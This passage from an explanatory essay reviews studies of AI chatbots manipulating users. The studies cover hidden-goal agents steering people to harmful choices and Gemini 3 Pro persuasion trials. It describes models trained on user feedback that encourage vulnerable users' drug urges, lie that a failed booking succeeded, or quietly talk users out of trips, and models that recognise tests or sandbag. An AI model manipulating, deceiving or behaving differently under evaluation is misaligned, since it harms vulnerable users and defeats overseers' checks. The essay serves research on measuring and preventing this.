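Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Suppose the company behind the bereaved woman's chatbot gives it a hidden goal of keeping her subscribed. One evening it tells her that people who haven't lost a parent can't really understand, and she decides not to ring her sister. She feels understood and gives the reply five stars. If the manipulation succeeds, she can't report it, because she believes the decision was her own.

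Sabour and colleagues found this gap between approval and influence in a trial with 233 people. Each person discussed imaginary dilemmas with one of three agents. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus established psychological tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, where the harmful options included blaming oneself, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second agent and 12.8% with the first. Yet 86.4% of people described the second agent as helpful, almost the same as for the first (87.1%).

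Only 8.1% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the second agent, though more people may have had doubts, since the researchers didn't ask about motives directly. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9% mentioned such signs when the agent used psychological tactics and 13.2% when it had only the hidden goal. The tactics didn't lead to more harmful choices, so a company that wanted to go unnoticed would have done better without them.

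### Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation without relying on people to notice it. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

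The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. For others, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterwards, everyone rated the topic again and faced two choices.

| Topic | Choice that cost nothing | Choice that cost money |
|---|---|---|
| A national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the US |
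| Dividing $1,000 of imaginary capital between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Invest some of a further $1 bonus |
| Two food supplements | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they were giving up real money, so their choices are better evidence than donations from an imaginary €10.

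| | Model compared with cards | Told to manipulate, compared with given only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed their views or signed, but donations did not differ significantly | No significant differences |
| Finance | More people changed their views or invested | Strengthened more people's existing views |
| Health | Reversed more views when told to manipulate, but strengthened fewer when given only a goal | Reversed more views |

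A language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when the tested model had only a goal, but the two versions' influence did not differ significantly.

The results rule out a large advantage for manipulative cues in these policy conversations, but the study could have missed a modest one. If the researchers spread participants evenly, each version of the model had about 1,100 people per topic. For a choice that about half of people make, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points. Each belief measure covered fewer people, because someone who already agreed with the model couldn't switch to its side.

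The cues may have had so little effect because both versions also used ordinary arguments. Someone who signed the petition after learning of a real drawback to a policy counted the same as someone who signed out of fear, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome persuasive efficacy. Counting cues shows that the model used manipulative cues, and comparing choices shows that its responses influenced people, but neither shows that the manipulation caused the influence.

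The researchers also looked at which cues were associated with changes of belief. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with people's choices.

The model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting, so we can't conclude that guilt backfires. To test whether it does, researchers could randomly assign people to a model that is allowed to use guilt or to one that isn't.

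Participants rated how enjoyable and helpful the model was, but not whether it had made them feel afraid or guilty. When an appeal to guilt failed to change a belief, the person may have been unmoved, or may have felt terrible but held firm. Both cases count as failed attempts under these measures, even though the second person was hurt. Asking a random half of the participants a few questions about fear and guilt would distinguish the two. Such questions would be essential in studies of mental health, companionship and romance, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest as further areas to study.

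Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. The comparison pooled people who had talked to the model with those who had read cards, so it may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, and it doesn't show that people in one country are more easily influenced by AI. Still, a test in one country is weak evidence for claims about another.

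### Detecting tactics and predicting their effects

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked whether software that detects manipulation can predict how much a conversation will change someone's mind. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For example, someone who chose loneliness rated the statement "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

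The researchers randomly varied whether the model had a hidden incentive, whether the incentive was harmful or benign, and whether the model had information about the user's background. One harmful incentive was to make the user more dependent on the chatbot.

The researchers then scored every conversation with methods from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a correlation of 0.14. A safety team that used these methods to rank conversations by their influence on users would do hardly better than chance. The methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, which most of them were designed to do.

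Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. Across four models, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best model's predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how much people's ratings changed (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

The typical errors are less impressive. People's ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would be wrong by that much. GPT-4o, the best model, was wrong by 14.3 points, and the other three were wrong by 15.6 to 16.6, about the same as predicting no change. Some of the correlation may also have come from the starting ratings, since a person who begins at 95 has little room to rise.

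This study measured belief change by self-report, though participants only had to say what they believed, not whether the chatbot had influenced them. They gave the second rating right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

### A chatbot that receives bodily signals

More capable systems may also have more information about the people they talk to. In the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, 24 people rated a chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it secretly received their heart rate and pupil size.

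Over the whole study, their ratings of the topic also shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

Reported feelings changed much less. Negative feelings were slightly stronger with the signals, which is right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). Positive feelings, valence, arousal and the sense of being in control did not differ significantly. These results don't show that the adaptation was emotionally neutral, because a comparison within 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting only effects of at least about 0.57 standard deviations (2.8 / √24). But a researcher who had collected only mood ratings would probably have missed that anything important had happened.

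It is also unclear whether the bodily signals made the chatbot more persuasive, because it always received them together with instructions to adapt its tone. A preliminary test separated the two, but it measured how the replies read, not whether they persuaded anyone. Judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the chatbot had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the signals.

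When the chatbot had people's heart and pupil data, it asked questions in fewer of its replies (68% compared with 92%), and the conversations were slightly shorter. A more assertive style alone might explain the ratings, even if the chatbot's guesses about people's feelings were worthless. Pupils also respond to effort and light, so those guesses could easily have been wrong. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another participant's data. If it persuaded people just as well, accurate sensing would not explain its persuasiveness.

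The effect of telling people about the sensing is even harder to judge, because participants always learned of it halfway through. Telling a random half of them at the start would separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of tiredness or familiarity. Disclosure may also protect people less than expected, since one participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

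### When a measure becomes a training target

Developers use measures such as thumbs-up ratings to train chatbots as well as to observe what they do, and this training changes what a high score means. The general problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose that a reply's score is

S = B + E

where B is its true benefit to the user and E is an error unrelated to B. If a developer selects replies with high scores, it will tend to select those with high benefits and those with lucky errors. When B and E follow bell-shaped distributions, the share of the gain in score that is real is

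variance of B / (variance of B + variance of E)

If true benefits and measurement errors have equal variances, on average half of the measured gain from choosing the top-scoring version is error. For example, suppose a company tries 100 versions of a chatbot, and both their true benefits and the measure's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will score about 7.1 points above average, but its true benefit will be only about 3.6 points above average.

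That is wasteful but not dangerous, because the winner is still better than average. Selection becomes harmful when whatever inflates the score also tends to reduce the benefit, as flattery might. The real share of the gain is then

covariance of B and S / variance of S

which can be negative. If the errors vary twice as much as the benefits and the two have a correlation of −0.6, the share is about −0.08. Every 10 points gained in score would cost users about 0.8 points of benefit.

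*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for training on human preferences. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. The analysis shows that this training will initially increase agreement if replies that endorse the user's belief receive a higher average reward than replies that don't. Biased human ratings can create this difference in reward, and the paper proposes a penalty on agreement to offset it.

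Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged those urges. The model gave mostly responsible advice at first, but began encouraging the urges within a few rounds of training.

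In a more realistic version, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. More of the same tests would not have revealed the behaviour, because their questions didn't contain the cues that triggered it.

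Attempts to fix the problem sometimes hid it. Mixing in safety training improved the model's results on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful replies. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. After researchers used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather.

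Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so their experiments can't show how many real users would. But it is plausible that some would, given that real users gave Claude more thumbs-up than average in potentially disempowering conversations.

Training can also corrupt measures of distress. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, they chose each reply by how likely it was to make the user agree. The share of user messages that showed distress fell by 2.9 percentage points, but users also wrote 2.4 fewer words per message, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less, not feeling better.

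When the researchers rewarded signs of therapeutic progress instead, users wrote more and expressed more negative feelings. A company that compared the two chatbots by the distress in their transcripts would therefore prefer the one that users opened up to less. These users were simulated, so nobody's distress changed, but the same could plausibly happen with real people. If the bereaved woman's chatbot agreed with everything she said, she might stop mentioning her father, and her transcripts would show less distress.

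For a live test, Zhu and colleagues used a reward that combined 26 signals, because they thought the simpler rewards might harm vulnerable users. About 6,700 people used each version over three weeks. The share who came back a week later was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version, and more of its users expressed positive feelings and insight. The researchers didn't measure symptoms of depression, so the test can't show whether users recovered.

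Flattery can also arise before a model is trained on people's approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then on examples of good replies, and then on people's preferences between replies. After the second stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

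This weakens the common claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, at least in models of this size. But it doesn't show that training on approval is safe. Example replies often come from older chatbots already trained on preferences, so approval may have shaped the second stage too. And none of the three models was repeatedly trained on users' own reactions, the process Williams and colleagues simulated.

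### Do held-out measures help?

Developers never use a held-out measure to train or choose a model. Its errors therefore don't affect which model they choose, so it can show how much of a gain is real. In the example with 100 versions, the winner scored 7.1 points above average on the measure used to pick it. On a second measure with unrelated errors, it would score about 3.6 points above average, which matches its true advantage.

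A second measure helps less if it shares a bias with the first. If half the error variance were common to both, perhaps because people rate flattering replies too highly on each, the second measure would show a gain of 5.3 points. Two approval ratings are therefore a poor check on each other. A measure with different weaknesses, such as how often people see their friends a month later, would be a better check.

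Meta has used something like this with its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The twelfth won 70.7% of comparisons, far more than usual, when scored by a reward model based on users' conversations, but only 43.7% when scored by a second model based on internal conversations. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

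Using the second measure, the researchers found that a model had learned to exploit the first. But their main goal was engagement, so a version that kept people chatting while making them lonelier could have passed. They decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up reactions. People often react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night, so this training would have rewarded flattery.

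Predicting approval more accurately doesn't solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on users' "love" reactions. Across ten earlier updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users reacted that way. Even so, according to the paper, the model would give too much weight to a positive tone if used alone.

Held-out measures also become less reliable with repeated use. If a company keeps rejecting versions of a model until one passes its loneliness survey, it is partly selecting for versions that pass because of the survey's errors. The company could reserve one measure for rare final checks, or have an outside group hold that measure and report only whether a model passed.

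### When a model recognises a test

All of these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, though it won't necessarily do so.

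Suppose a model manipulates people in 10% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Researchers would observe manipulation in only 2% of test conversations. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. To correct it, researchers would need to know how often the model had recognised that it was being tested. A more capable model would probably recognise more tests.

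A model may recognise that it is being tested, especially with simulated users, because they tend to be more forthcoming than real people. Tests with human participants are harder to recognise, but an experiment in which everyone discusses the same three policies may still look artificial. Akbulut and colleagues avoided part of this problem by telling the model to manipulate, which tests what it can do instead of what it tends to do. But a model could still deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

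The most reliable way to keep a model from detecting a test is to measure effects outside the conversation. If consenting users talk to a chatbot as usual, and researchers ask about their mood by text message the next morning, the conversation contains no sign of a test. Researchers should also include users who seem vulnerable, or replay such users' real conversations with their permission, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only with certain people.

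### Safety frameworks and the law

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model develops them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold.

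OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the issue through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. The original 2023 framework had tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a medium risk. There is a reasonable case for the change, since thresholds work best for dangers that appear at a recognisable level of capability, and persuasion may have no such level. But a usage policy doesn't oblige a company to measure anything before release.

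Neither approach is well suited to emotional harm. A chatbot could make a small share of its users dependent on it without changing anyone's politics or finances. It could also do what the companion apps' farewell messages do, on a larger scale, while staying well below a threshold for severe harm in high-stakes settings.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The ban has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It has several conditions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

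| Condition in Article 5 | Evidence that could show it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Coded transcripts and the system's instructions | A hidden goal can work without recognisable tactics |
| This appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Questions about what people understood | People may feel well informed |
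| They make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Random assignment to another version | It shows an average effect, not what one person would have done |
| The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Follow-up over weeks, and health records | Researchers can't ethically cause such harm |

The third condition closely resembles the definition of an effect as a comparison between two possible outcomes. The ban can apply even if a company didn't intend the distortion, because it covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Grief isn't on that list, so the bereaved woman would probably have to rely on the first ban.

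She would find it hard to prove her case. Skipping one evening's call to her sister isn't significant harm, and if she lost touch with her family over two years, she would have to show that the chatbot was responsible. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also evaluate attempts to manipulate, whether or not they succeed. Developers can observe a model's behaviour before release, but the harm it causes may not appear until later. This is a good reason to count manipulative cues, even though they are a poor guide to how much people are influenced.

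### Extrapolating from today's models

The models in these experiments are dated. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 are older still. How well their results apply to later systems depends on what makes a system manipulative.

There are good reasons to expect manipulation to become a bigger problem as systems become more capable. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, a model needed only a hidden goal, and no special tactics, to steer people. A more capable model could pursue such a goal over months, remembering what had worked with a particular user. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the problem comes from the feedback rather than the training method. A future chatbot might also read faces, voices and heart rates more accurately than the one Wei and colleagues tested.

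The strongest evidence that more capable models aren't necessarily much more manipulative comes from research on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 people. Making models larger and tailoring arguments to individuals both had fairly small effects on persuasion. Extra training for persuasiveness and instructions to pack replies with information had larger effects. If that pattern holds, the danger of manipulation depends more on what developers train a model to do than on its general capability.

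But Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions, mostly after a single conversation, which is weak evidence about long relationships with companion chatbots. Facts are unlikely to be the main reason someone grows attached to a chatbot. Extra training for persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Commercial pressure could push developers towards similar training for engagement, as Meta's chatbots show, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

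The numbers from current studies are a poor basis for forecasts. A cue rate of 8.8% describes one model with one set of instructions, and a later model might use fewer recognisable cues while influencing people more. Counting cues will probably become less informative as models improve, and so will asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups should be less affected, because they don't require anyone to know how the influence works.

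For instance, a company could ask for volunteers and keep a random tenth of them on an older model for six months. Researchers would then compare the two groups' loneliness, spending and contact with friends. If the newer model had isolated people in a way nobody had thought to look for, the difference could still show up. But volunteers who found the older model dull could use another company's chatbot instead, and the comparison would then understate the newer model's effect.
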